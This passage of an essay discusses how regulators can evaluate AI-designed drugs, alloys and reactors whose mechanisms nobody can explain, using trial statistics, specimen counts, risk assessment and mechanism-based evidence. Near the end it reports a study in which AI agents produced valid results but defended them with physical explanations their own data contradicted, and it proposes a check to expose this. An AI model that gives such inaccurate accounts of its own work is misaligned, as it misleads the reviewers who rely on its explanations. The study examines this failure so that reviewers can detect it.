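US law likewise requires a company to show in well-controlled studies that its drug works, but not why. Under federal labelling rules, the company must summarise in the prescribing information how the drug acts in people, or state that this is unknown. For example, the label of Cobenfy, a schizophrenia drug the FDA approved in 2024, describes the mechanism of its active ingredient as unclear and names the receptors that probably matter.

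The number of medicines like this depends on what counts as an explanation. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, started from estimates that 7% of approved drugs had no known primary target and up to 18% had no well-defined mechanism. They used software to predict targets from the drugs' chemical structures, then searched the literature for confirmation. This left only 13 FDA-approved drugs with no known target. Such drugs are therefore rare, but there are probably many more for which researchers know the target but not how acting on it helps patients recover.

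The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that lithium calmed patients with mania, and later trials confirmed that it prevents relapses. It inhibits several enzymes, but researchers still disagree about which of them matter. They also disagree about how paracetamol relieves pain, although doctors first gave it to patients in the 1890s. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s. For much of the twentieth century, scientists thought these drugs worked by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells, because the more fat-soluble ones are more potent. Most now think they act on proteins in those membranes, but scientists have not agreed on how this removes consciousness.

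These examples are good evidence against premise 2, but doctors understand more about the drugs than the bare list suggests. They know that lithium leaves the body through the kidneys and that its toxic level in the blood is not far above the useful one, so they test patients' blood and are careful about combining lithium with drugs that affect the kidneys. They can explain paracetamol's main danger far better than its benefit. In the 1970s researchers found that the liver turns some of the drug into a toxic by-product, which a substance called glutathione normally neutralises. An overdose uses up the glutathione. This discovery led to acetylcysteine, an antidote that helps the liver make more glutathione and that nobody would have found through a trial of ordinary doses.

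### Putting reliability before explanation

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London used drugs like these to defend opaque AI. Some critics wanted hospitals to avoid diagnostic systems whose reasoning nobody can follow, even if those systems are more accurate. London replied that doctors are right to use treatments they can't explain. Medical knowledge of causes is patchy and often wrong, so a persuasive explanation is a poor guide to whether a treatment works, and careful testing is a better one. He therefore wants regulators to require proof that a system is reliable for a particular task, and to confine its use to that task.

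The history of heart drugs strongly supports London's argument. In the 1980s doctors knew that extra heartbeats after a heart attack signaled higher risk, and they had drugs that suppressed them, so it seemed obvious that survivors should take the drugs. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of them, encainide and flecainide, with placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo. Cardiologists understood how the drugs affected heart rhythm, but the deaths in the trial showed that they were wrong about what this would do for patients.

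Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) responded to London's argument in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. They point out that a system's accuracy only helps patients if doctors respond sensibly to its output. Doctors may do this better when they can follow the system's reasoning, so a less accurate system could produce better results. This is a fair objection to judging a diagnostic tool by its test scores alone. It applies less to a drug trial in which ordinary doctors use the drug as they normally would, because any trouble they have with it will lower the measured benefit.

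London's rule faces a more serious difficulty outside the tested task, where knowing the mechanism helps most. Doctors routinely give drugs to patients who are older, sicker or on more medicines than anyone in the trial. The rule seems to require agencies to limit an unexplained drug to the kinds of patients who took part in its trials, which would deny it to many others who might benefit.

Eamon Duede (2023) makes a related argument about research in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*. Philosophers of science have long separated how people arrive at a claim from how they justify it. Duede thinks that using an opaque AI system to arrive at a claim does no harm as long as scientists justify the claim independently. One of his cases comes from knot theory. Mathematicians trained a neural network to predict one property of a knot from several others, then formed a conjecture based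 on which inputs mattered most to its predictions. They went on to prove a theorem, which people can trust without understanding the network.

The mathematicians in that case understood their own proof, whereas no one understands why an unexplained drug works, so all the justification has to come from the trial. Duede's argument still applies because a trial is independent of the design process in the sense he needs. The FDA's draft guidance on AI is consistent with this view because it leaves out early drug discovery.

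How companies find drug candidates can affect how reliable a positive trial result is. Suppose companies bring 1,000 drugs to a final trial and 100 of them work. The trial passes 90% of the drugs that work and, by chance, 2.5% of those that don't. About 90 good drugs and 22 useless ones pass, so a drug that passes has an 80% chance of working. Now suppose a new AI system produces the candidates and only 10 in 1,000 work. About 9 good drugs and 25 useless ones pass, and the chance falls to 27%. An agency that knows nothing about how the candidates were found cannot tell which of these chances applies.

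Requiring a second trial mostly solves this problem. In the bad case, about eight good drugs and fewer than one useless drug would pass both trials, so the chance that a successful drug works rises to 93%. The FDA has traditionally asked for two trials. But repeating a trial doesn't protect against a drug that reliably improves the measurement and does nothing for the patient. A system searching for molecules that raise lung capacity might find one that does so for a few months without slowing the disease. Investigators would also need to measure another outcome, such as survival.

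### How many people and how many specimens

Trials are weaker at ruling out harm than at showing benefit, for reasons that are easy to calculate. Suppose that a drug causes liver failure in a share *p* of the people who take it. The chance that *n* people all escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If none of them has liver failure, investigators can exclude, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that would have made such luck less than 5% likely. The limit is where

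(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

If 3,000 people take a drug in a trial and none of them has liver failure, the trial excludes only risks above 1 in 1,000. If a million people later took the drug, up to 1,000 of them could have liver failure without contradicting the trial. With 300 people, the limit is 1 in 100. These figures count only the people who took the drug, so a trial with a placebo group of equal size needs twice as many. They also assume that the harm stands out. If patients often have heart attacks anyway, a few extra ones are easy to miss, and the investigators have to compare rates between the groups. Harms that are rarer, or that take longer to appear than the trial lasts, are usually discovered only after release.

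Engineers use the same arithmetic for materials. Suppose an AI system designs an alloy for aircraft and nobody understands why it is strong. Engineers need a strength value that at least 90% of the alloy exceeds. They can break *n* specimens and use the strength of the weakest. This value will be too high only if every specimen came from the strongest 90% of the material, which has a probability of 0.9ⁿ. That probability is 5.2% with 28 specimens and 4.7% with 29, so 29 specimens are enough for 95% confidence.

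If 99% of a material exceeds a given strength, the probability that n randomly chosen specimens all exceed it is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 299 specimens. US aviation rules require the 99% figure where the failure of a single part would make a component lose its structural integrity. They accept 90% where other parts would safely take over the load.

Engineers can test far fewer specimens if they have good reason to think that the strengths follow a bell curve. Ten are then enough for the 90% figure, which they calculate by subtracting 2.36 standard deviations from the average. With an unfamiliar alloy they may have no such reason, and a few unusually weak pieces could make the result badly wrong.

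The 299 specimens also cover only the conditions in which the engineers broke them. Testing at five temperatures and three levels of humidity would take 15 sets, or 4,485 specimens, and would still leave out salt water, vibration and age. Someone who knew what weakens the alloy would know which few of these tests to run. Without that knowledge, a manufacturer can partly make up for it by paying for more tests. Breaking a few thousand pieces of metal is feasible, and far easier than giving an unexplained drug to as many patients in 15 different states of health.

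### AI-designed drugs so far

Drugs that AI helped design have gone through the same trials as any others. The best known is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. In its Phase 2a trial, investigators in China randomly assigned 71 patients to four groups of roughly equal size. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, three groups took 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day, and the fourth took a placebo. All patients continued their usual treatment during the 12-week trial.

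The investigators mainly measured safety. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports similar rates of adverse events in all four groups. But only about 53 people took the drug, so a harm that none of them suffered could still affect more than 1 in 20 patients.

The lung-capacity results attracted more attention. In the trial's published report, patients on the highest daily dose in a single pill gained an average of 98.4 mL (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9), while those on placebo lost an average of 20.3 mL (95% confidence interval for the change −116.1 to 75.6). A rough calculation from these intervals puts the difference between the groups at 119 mL, plus or minus about 130 mL. The result is encouraging, but that range includes zero, so the drug might have no effect on lung capacity.

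The Phase 3 trial should settle this. According to AIAIAI.FYI, about 320 patients at 47 centres in China are due to take rentosertib or a placebo for a year. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results.

Lirafugratinib treats bile duct cancer in patients whose tumours have a rearranged copy of the FGFR2 gene. The FDA (2026) approved it on a different kind of evidence, a trial in which all 116 patients took the drug and knew they were taking it. Tumours shrank substantially in 46% of patients, and Elevar Therapeutics (2026), which sells the drug, reports that these responses lasted a median of 11.8 months.

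Without a control group, the FDA needed another way to know what would have happened to these patients without treatment. It could draw on long experience that such tumours hardly ever shrink on their own. This knowledge is a weaker substitute for a control group when interpreting another of Elevar's figures, a median of 11.3 months before the cancer grew or the patient died. That figure depends on how fast these particular cancers would have grown anyway.

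Relay Therapeutics, which discovered lirafugratinib, relied only partly on machine learning, so people dispute whether it is the first AI-designed drug on the US market. The FDA can't settle this because its approval records, as IntuitionLabs notes, do not classify drugs by whether anyone used AI to find them.

People also disagree about whether to call zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Nimbus discovered and sold to Takeda, AI-designed. BioSpace uses the label in its headline, *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. Nimbus's head of research rejects the description "first AI-approved drug" for the compound, which the company identified in 2020 using physics-based simulation as well as machine learning.

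China's regulator has given conditional approval to Mprosevir, a COVID-19 drug that Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* presents as the country's first AI-assisted innovative drug. Researchers first used a chemical method to narrow a library of 49 billion compounds to more than 100 candidates. An AI model then cut these to nine, six of which proved highly active. The model's help in narrowing the search was useful but far short of superhuman drug design.

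Zasocitinib has the best evidence of the group. Takeda (2026) ran two randomised, double-blind trials that compared it with a placebo and with apremilast, an existing pill. After 16 weeks these shares of patients had clear or almost clear skin:

| Trial | Zasocitinib | Apremilast | Placebo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 71.4% | 32.1% | 10.7% |
| Second | 69.2% | 29.7% | 12.6% |

Chance can't plausibly explain differences of this size. The FDA's decision is due in the first quarter of 2027, according to Takeda.

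The same trials also show the limits of simply comparing groups of patients. Serious adverse events affected 3.0% of patients on zasocitinib, 1.5% on apremilast and fewer than 1% on placebo. Takeda describes zasocitinib as generally well tolerated and reports no new safety signals. To judge that assessment, the FDA's reviewers have to look at what the events were and whether the drug could have caused them. Knowing what the drug does in the immune system is very useful for this.

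Several groups have tried to count how often AI-assisted drugs get through each phase. Heffernan collects figures from two consultancies, Boston Consulting Group and Oliver Wyman, and from a *Cancer Treatment Reviews* analysis of 129 drugs. The last two rows give figures for all drugs from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry body, and from the FDA.

| Drugs counted | Pass Phase 1 | Pass Phase 2 |
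| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-assisted (Boston Consulting Group) | 80% to 90% | about 40% |
| AI-assisted (*Cancer Treatment Reviews*) | 77.8% | 19.5% |
| AI-assisted (Oliver Wyman) | no figure | 45% |
| All drugs (Biotechnology Innovation Organization) | 52% | 29% |
| All drugs (FDA) | about 70% | about 33% |

AI-assisted drugs seem to do better than average in Phase 1, though the advantage is small if the FDA's figure is the right comparison. In Phase 2, the counts differ so much that they could support almost any view. About half the programmes in Oliver Wyman's count were still running. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* warns that companies use the label "AI-discovered" in different ways, and that much of the data behind the Boston Consulting Group figures comes from the companies themselves.

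*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a sensible interpretation. Phase 1 mostly tests whether the molecule behaves well in the body, and AI is good at designing molecules that do. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, which depends on how the disease works. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, Bender and colleagues doubt the first part of this interpretation. They attribute the high Phase 1 rates partly to companies' preference for well-studied biology, where unpleasant surprises are less likely.

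Trials have shown that some AI-assisted drugs fail. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial. Schrödinger, which makes software for designing molecules, stopped developing a leukaemia drug in 2025 after two deaths that the drug may have contributed to. Investigators could see these results without examining the software.

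Chemists can explain how all of these molecules act on their targets. Rentosertib attaches to TNIK by forming hydrogen bonds at one point and filling a deep pocket nearby. Lirafugratinib's lead investigator explains that the drug bonds permanently to the FGFR2 protein and has little effect on related proteins, which should reduce side effects. None of this tests the pessimist's worry that a superhuman system might produce a drug whose action nobody could explain.

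The psoriasis results would be just as convincing if Takeda had never named the drug's target, because the calculation of the drug's effect uses only the random assignment and the state of patients' skin. Knowing the target did help the company with the rest of the testing.

### What a trial takes for granted

Which patients a trial should enrol often depends on how the drug works. Lirafugratinib's developers enrolled people with rearranged FGFR2 because the drug blocks the protein made from that gene. Without knowing this, they might have tested it on everyone with bile duct cancer. If only one in ten of those patients could benefit, the average effect would have been a tenth as large. The trial would then have needed roughly 100 times as many patients, because the number needed to detect an effect rises with the inverse square of its size. Doctors diagnose bile duct cancer in about 8,000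 Americans a year, so such a trial would be close to impossible, and a valuable drug would have appeared not to work.

An AI that designs a drug could name a marker for the patients who would benefit. Doctors could test the claim by enrolling people with and without the marker, even if they did not know why it mattered. But doctors also have to define the disease and diagnose it correctly, and this knowledge has to come from medicine. If a third of the patients in a trial of a drug for lung scarring turned out to have some other illness, the investigators would learn little from the average result.

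They also need to know what to measure. Patients want clear skin for its own sake. Lung capacity and tumour size matter mainly because they tend to go along with how long and how well people live, and in the heart trial such a link failed badly. These links may be especially unreliable for a drug that works in an entirely new way, since doctors established them by watching patients on older treatments or on none. It is safest to measure survival or daily functioning directly, which takes longer and needs more patients but requires almost no theory.

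A trial's results also may not hold for other patients. Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial will take place only in China. A doctor in Brazil who relies on it has to assume that her patients don't differ from those in the trial in any way that matters, such as in their genes, other medicines or usual standard of care. People who know how a drug works can judge which of these differences are likely to matter. Without that knowledge, researchers have to run trials in more places, which is slow but feasible for a common disease.

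Finally, the product on sale has to be the same as the product in the trial. In 2007 and 2008, some batches of heparin, a blood thinner made from pig intestines, contained a cheaper substance similar enough to pass the standard tests. Patients had severe reactions, and dozens died. Chemists found the contaminant only with more detailed analysis. The original heparin trials were still valid, but they hadn't tested the contaminated product.

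For a small molecule, chemists can largely guard against this by measuring its structure and purity, without knowing how it acts on the body. This is harder for a new material, whose strength may depend on the size of its crystals, a trace of some impurity or the speed at which it cooled. The figure from 299 specimens holds only for material that matches them in the features that matter. If nobody knows what those features are, the manufacturer has to keep the whole process fixed and go on breaking samples from every batch. The AI system that designed the material could list the features to control, and engineers could check each one by changing it and seeing whether specimens got weaker, but, as with a designer's list of hazards, they could not check any that the list left out.

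## Covering harms that tests before release cannot show

A trial of 3,000 people will probably miss a liver failure that affects one patient in 10,000, and a one-year trial will miss a cancer that takes ten years to grow. Nobody can measure the risk of a meltdown by breaking the cooling pipes of a few hundred reactors. When a harm is too rare, too slow or too destructive to test for, a regulator can ask scientists to predict it from theory, require a design that limits the damage, or release the product in stages and monitor the effects. Most regulators do some of each. Prediction requires by far the most understanding of the product, so it is the hardest of the three to use when no human understands the science behind the product.

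### Predicting how often a reactor will fail

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, uses a benchmark of no more than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 reactor-years. By the 3/*n* rule from drug trials, showing that a design meets this benchmark would take about 30,000 reactor-years without such an accident. All the world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five of them have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, though mostly for older designs. A company with ten reactors of a new type would have to run them for 3,000 years without such an accident to show from experience alone that the design meets the benchmark.

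Engineers instead estimate the rate from smaller failures that happen often enough to count. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they list the events that could start an accident, follow each one through the safety systems that should stop it, and multiply the probabilities at each step. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years and has two diesel generators, either of which can keep the core cool. Each fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000, and the core overheats about once in 200,000 reactor-years. Plant staff test the generators regularly, so they know the one-in-100 failure rate quite well.

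The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the generators fail independently. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as bad fuel, the core overheats about once in 18,500 reactor-years, more than ten times as often as if the failures were independent. At Fukushima, a tsunami flooded generators that were meant to back each other up. The calculation leaves out any hazard that nobody listed, so reactor engineers have the same problem as officials who choose which hazards to look for in a drug.

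Still, the method has had successes. Norman Rasmussen of MIT led the first large study of this kind for the US government in 1975. His team found that small leaks and operator mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that regulators had focused on. Four years later, a stuck valve and a series of operator mistakes caused about half the core at Three Mile Island to melt.

A risk assessment also assumes that a safety system will cool the core once it starts. That was hard to establish for the AP600, a reactor that Westinghouse submitted for approval in June 1992. Its emergency cooling relied on gravity, natural circulation, condensation, evaporation and stored energy instead of powered pumps. These drive the flow only weakly, so a little steam in the wrong place might hold it up. Westinghouse had computer codes to predict the water's behavior, but it needed evidence that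 they were right.

The company tested single components first and then ran two series of tests on scale models of the whole cooling system. One model, in Italy, had the full height and pressure of the real plant but only 1/395 of its power and volume. Engineers simulated thirteen accidents on it. They kept the full height because the force that drives water round such a system depends on the height of the column and on the difference in density between its hot and cold sides. However, a vessel of the same height and 1/395 of the volume is about 20 times narrower and has about 20 times as much wall for each litre of water, so it loses heat much faster. Engineers could allow for this because they knew which forces and flows mattered. Without that knowledge, they could not have decided which features of the plant a small model has to share.

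Besides using Westinghouse's results, the NRC arranged its own tests on a large model in Japan. Its staff also did independent analyses before accepting the design in the *Final Safety Evaluation Report Related to Certification of the AP600 Standard Design* (1998). The review took more than six years. For the larger AP1000, the NRC sponsored eight more tests at Oregon State University, which covered accidents beyond those the design had to withstand.

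Reviewers needed to know how water boils, condenses and flows, which engineers had studied for generations, but not how Westinghouse had thought of the design. They could evaluate an AI-designed reactor the same way if it cooled itself with water through an unusual arrangement of pipes. A reactor would be harder to evaluate if it used a new coolant whose behaviour only the AI system's own theory described. Engineers could still compare the system's computer code with experiments and reasonably trust it between the conditions they had tested. But a full-size plant lies outside those conditions, and to trust the code there they would need some reason to think that nothing new happens at the larger size.

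### What American reactor rules accept as proof

US law allows all of these kinds of evidence. Under Part 53, the NRC's newest set of licensing rules, a company must demonstrate that each required safety feature works across the conditions it will meet during the plant's lifetime. It can use analysis, test programmes, prototypes, operating experience or a combination of these. eCFR's *Design and Analysis Requirements*, the government's online text of these rules, also requires a probabilistic or other systematic risk assessment, which the owner must update at least every five years. The company must qualify its computer codes for the range of conditions in which it uses them. It must also show that the plant would survive certain serious accidents using only safety-grade equipment and approved human actions.

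All of these requirements can be met without a human being able to explain the equations in a code. In practice, though, a reviewer who couldn't explain them would find it hard to tell what range of conditions the tests had covered.

Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Companies can still apply under the older, more prescriptive Parts 50 and 52, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains.

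Later in 2026 the NRC finalised an amendment to Parts 50 and 53 that also lets companies demonstrate safety with evidence from demonstration reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has authorised. Companies must still identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect the safety of the commercial plant, as ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports. A demonstration reactor can be very useful for checking a computer code, but it provides almost no direct evidence about rare accidents, since five years without an accident rule out only accidents that happen more often than about once in 20 months.

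Opponents of the amendment feared that it would weaken independent civilian oversight, partly because some of the military data may be classified. The NRC replied that it will keep reviewing every application independently, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. Independent review depends on the agency's staff, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had been losing its most senior and experienced people. In November the NRC also narrowed the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). This committee had contributed a report to the AP600 evaluation. An agency with fewer experts has to accept more of an applicant's analysis without checking it, which would be especially risky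 if the applicant did not understand the analysis either.

### Predicting eleven years from five weeks

Part 53 also requires companies to evaluate how age, heat, fatigue and radiation might slowly weaken important parts. For example, a metal part under load at high temperature stretches a little every day, which engineers call creep, and eventually breaks. If the part has to last 100,000 hours, a bit more than 11 years, its manufacturer won't want to test it for that long before selling it. Engineers therefore test the metal at a higher temperature, where it breaks sooner, and use the result to estimate how long it will last at its operating temperature.

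Frank Larson and James Miller of General Electric published a widely used conversion in 1952. It assumes that heat speeds up creep in the same way that it speeds up many chemical reactions. The time to failure *t* at an absolute temperature *T* is then

*t* = *A* e^(*Q*/*RT*)

where *Q* is the energy barrier that the process has to overcome, *R* is the gas constant and *A* is another constant. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

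*T* × (*C* + log₁₀ *t*) = *Q* / 2.3*R*

where *C* stands for −log₁₀ *A*. The right-hand side is the same at every temperature as long as the load and the process stay the same. For many alloys *C* is near 20 when *t* is in hours.

Suppose the part has to survive 100,000 hours at 850 °C, or 1,123.15 kelvin. The logarithm of 100,000 is 5, so the left-hand side is 1,123.15 × (20 + 5), or about 28,079. At 950 °C, or about 1,223 kelvin, the same value requires log₁₀ *t* to be 28,079/1,223 − 20, or about 2.96, which makes *t* roughly 900 hours. If the metal survives five and a half weeks at 950 °C, the formula predicts that it will last more than 11 years at 850 °C.

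Engineers can do this calculation without knowing why the alloy is strong, but the result is sensitive to *C*. If the true constant for a new alloy were 15, the same 900 hours would be equivalent to only about 36,000 hours, or four years, at 850 °C. Engineers can measure *C* by breaking specimens at several temperatures.

A change of process is harder to deal with. Suppose the alloy can fail in two ways. The first takes 900 hours at 950 °C and 100,000 hours at 850 °C, as the formula predicts. The second takes 3,000 hours at 950 °C but only 20,000 at 850 °C, because a lower temperature slows it less. In tests at 950 °C, every specimen fails in the first way, so the engineers never see the second. In service at 850 °C, the parts break after 20,000 hours, a fifth of the predicted life.

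An intermediate test might not help much. At 900 °C, the formula predicts that the alloy will last about 8,600 hours, but the second process would break it after about 7,400. In creep tests, the lifetimes of identical specimens often differ by more than that, so engineers who spent most of a year on the test might see nothing wrong.

They would do better to stop some tests at 850 °C after a few thousand hours and look at the metal under a microscope. They could check whether early cracks were running along the boundaries between crystals or through the crystals, and whether brittle particles had formed that did not appear at 950 °C. This takes a good knowledge of how metals fail in general, but not the AI system's theory of why this alloy is strong. However, a truly new kind of material might fail in a way that no metallurgist would recognise.

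### When a mechanism counts as evidence

Animal tests, reactor codes and the use of a drug in patients unlike those in its trial all rely on the same assumption. Results carry over from tested to untested conditions only if the relevant process stays the same or changes in a way someone can predict. Outcome evidence from the tested conditions cannot establish this by itself, so premise 2 of the pessimist's argument is strongest here.

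Philosophers of medicine have debated a broader claim, now called the Russo-Williamson thesis. In 2007 Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that establishing a cause in medicine normally requires evidence both that it makes a difference to the outcome and that a mechanism connects the two. On this view, each kind of evidence makes up for the weaknesses of the other. A correlation may come from chance or a hidden common cause, and a known mechanism may have little effect because the body often has other mechanisms that cancel it out.

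Jeremy Howick and other critics think that good comparative studies can be enough, because randomisation already deals with hidden common causes and doctors' beliefs about mechanisms have often misled them, as they did with the heart-rhythm drugs of the 1980s. They can also cite Ignaz Semmelweis, who in 1847 made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The death rate among the mothers fell from 18% in April to about 2% in June. Semmelweis blamed particles from corpses, and many doctors rejected his conclusion partly because it didn't fit any mechanism they accepted. A strict version of the thesis seems to justify their rejection, although mothers died while doctors waited for a better explanation.

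Defenders can reply that the thesis requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, not the details, and that a large, well-run trial can supply this too. That makes the thesis easier to believe, but it also means that an unexplained drug that has passed good trials needs almost no further evidence. The critics seem to be right about patients who resemble those in the trial, but the thesis is more convincing for other patients.

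Even then, researchers may not need to know the complete mechanism. Critics of animal research have argued that its reasoning is circular, because scientists must know that the mechanism is the same in rats and people before they can apply a result from one to the other, but if they already know how it works in people, they hardly need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel replied in 2008 that scientists need to compare only the stages where the two species are likely to differ. For TGN1412, the antibody that put six volunteers in intensive care, the crucial comparison was whether monkeys' memory T cells carry the same target as humans'. A researcher who thought to check this could have done so without a full theory of the immune system.

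### Known mechanisms in place of large trials

The FDA has recently begun to set out how a well-understood mechanism can make up for a shortage of patients. Its model is the case of a baby known as KJ, who had CPS1 deficiency, a very rare and dangerous genetic disease. Doctors made a gene-editing treatment for his mutation, and in mice it edited 42% of liver cells, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA illuminates new approval pathway for bespoke gene editing therapies*. A randomised trial was impossible because so few people could have taken part.

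The FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*, a February 2026 draft, covers treatments of this kind. A company has to identify the abnormality that causes the disease, aim the treatment at it or at a closely related process, and know how patients fare without treatment. It must then confirm that the treatment hit its target and show that patients improved. The FDA expects that one small but well-controlled study could be enough if the company adds confirmatory evidence, which can include data on the mechanism. Patients' earlier condition and records of untreated patients can replace a control group.

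A second draft, from 27 October 2026, goes further. One licence could cover many versions of a gene-editing treatment, each for a different mutation. The company would define in advance how far the versions may differ and which laboratory tests each must pass. After approval, it could usually add a new version on laboratory evidence alone. Akin's *FDA Focuses On Individualized Gene Therapy Development* (2026) notes that laboratory evidence is enough only where its link to effects in patients is well understood and predictable. Otherwise the FDA expects clinical data. The public could comment until 27 November, and the guidance is still a draft.

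The reasoning is sensible because the versions differ so little. Peter Marks, who then ran the FDA's biologics centre, estimated in 2024 that gene-editing products for different liver conditions would be 99.9% identical, according to BioSpace's *Plug-and-play gene therapy*. Beam Therapeutics is running a trial of a treatment for phenylketonuria, an inherited disease that several mutations can cause. If it works for some of these mutations, there is a strong case that changing only the part that finds the faulty DNA will make it work for others.

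But knowing how a treatment works is much stronger evidence that it should be effective than that it is safe. If ten patients take it and none is seriously harmed, the true risk of serious harm could still be as high as one in four. An edit in the wrong place or a reaction to the particles that carry the treatment could cause such harm. The February draft calls for laboratory tests of both risks, and the FDA may require companies to keep collecting safety data after approval. An FDA official told reporters that the agency could withdraw a treatment if the follow-up is disappointing. Withdrawal would protect future patients but would not undo a permanent edit in patients already treated.

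Even if an AI system designed such a treatment by methods that nobody can follow, scientists could read the DNA of treated cells and see whether the intended letter had changed, so the treatment's mechanism would be clear. A molecule that cured the same disease by an unknown mechanism would not qualify. Its maker would have to run ordinary trials, which are feasible for psoriasis but often impossible for a disease with a dozen known patients. People with very rare diseases therefore have the most to lose if AI-made science can't be explained.

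### Right answers with wrong explanations

Rules like these give companies a good reason to supply explanations, and an AI system can write one for almost any product. In June 2026 Steven Eulig, a physicist at Harvard, reported in *Position* a test of how reliable such explanations are. Eulig gave AI agents a simulation of a light detector buried in ice and asked whether the timing of the light could distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons. One reliable method is to measure the share of light that arrives within about a nanosecond of the first flash. This share is larger for muons.

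Eulig ran the task 20 times with Claude Opus 4.6 and 8 times in total with two Gemini 2.5 models. In 4 of the Claude runs and 3 of the Gemini runs, the agent's result held up where the agent had tested it, but the agent defended it with physics that its own data contradicted.

Three of the Claude agents made the same mistake. They measured the share of photons that arrived in the first fifth or quarter of each event's own duration. When the particle passed 10 metres from the detector, this share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, so the agents concluded that electrons produce the sharper initial burst. Muons actually produce the sharper burst, with 37% of their photons arriving in a fixed one-nanosecond window, compared with 17% for electrons. The electrons had produced about eight times as many photons, and a few late ones stretched the total duration, so most of the others fell into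 its first quarter. At 25 metres both particles produced only about four photons per event, and the agents' measure gave 51% for each. The measure had separated the particles at 10 metres because electrons produced more photons, which the agents had misunderstood, and it stopped working when the photon counts were similar.

An agent can be honest about someone else's mistake and still give a wrong explanation of its own choices. When Eulig planted a false hint in the instructions, all five Claude agents that saw it rejected it on the evidence, but one of them then defended its choice of method with claims that its own data refuted.

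Eulig proposes a check that takes little effort. A reviewer uses the agent's explanation to predict what will happen under a condition that the agent did not use to support it, then runs the simulation under that condition. The check can refute an explanation but cannot prove it. It exposed four of the seven wrong explanations. For the other three, Eulig had to compare the agents' measure with one he already knew to be sound, which would be impossible for a real discovery.

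The study is small. Eulig classified the runs by himself, used a single kind of simulation and devised the checks after finding the cases. Newer models have also replaced the ones he tested. His results show that this kind of failure happens but not how common it is now. He also accepts that checking results alone is defensible when people will use a system under the conditions in which they tested it.

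The check is still promising for regulators because they can use it without following the explanation. An official who doesn't understand a theory about an alloy can ask how long the alloy should last at a new temperature and then order the test. But someone has to choose a condition where a wrong theory would predict a clearly different result, which isn't easy. In the earlier example, the right and wrong accounts of the alloy differed by only 1,200 hours at 900 °C. Regulators also can't run the check under the conditions that matter most when those are too slow or destructive to test.

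### Limiting the damage by design

Engineers can try to limit the harm from a failure even if nobody can predict it well. At Three Mile Island, the containment building around the reactor kept in nearly all the radioactive material, although about half the core had melted. The Chernobyl reactor had no comparable building, and its explosion and fire spread radioactive material across Europe. Engineers can work out what a containment building can withstand from the long-understood strength of steel and concrete, without knowing exactly how the core will fail.

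Designers have to know the worst load that a building might face. At Fukushima, hot metal around the fuel reacted with steam and produced hydrogen, which leaked out and blew apart the outer buildings. Still, setting an upper limit is usually much easier than predicting what will happen. Chemists can measure how much heat and gas a small sample of a new material gives off without being able to explain the reaction. A designer can then limit how much of the material the plant holds.

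US rules allow extra protection while a new reactor design is being tested. A company can build a prototype plant to test new safety features. The eCFR defines a prototype as a plant that is similar to the planned design in all features and size but may have additional safety features. This seems a good approach for a reactor that relies on unfamiliar science, although it won't reveal a fault that takes decades to develop.

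Safety margins can also limit harm, but they often rely on more theory than they seem to. A manufacturer that is unsure about the alloy might run it at 800 °C instead of 850 °C. According to the Larson-Miller formula, this would extend the alloy's life from 100,000 hours to about 1.5 million. If the imagined second process were at work, its life would rise only from 20,000 hours to about 59,000. It would be safer to use the alloy only where a second part, made of ordinary steel, could take over the load, because that margin depends only on the strength of steel.

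Many products have no equivalent of a containment building, because a drug has to enter the body to work and a fertiliser has to go on the field. Regulators can restrict who uses such products and how much, but otherwise they have to rely on noticing harm soon after release.

### Watching a product after release

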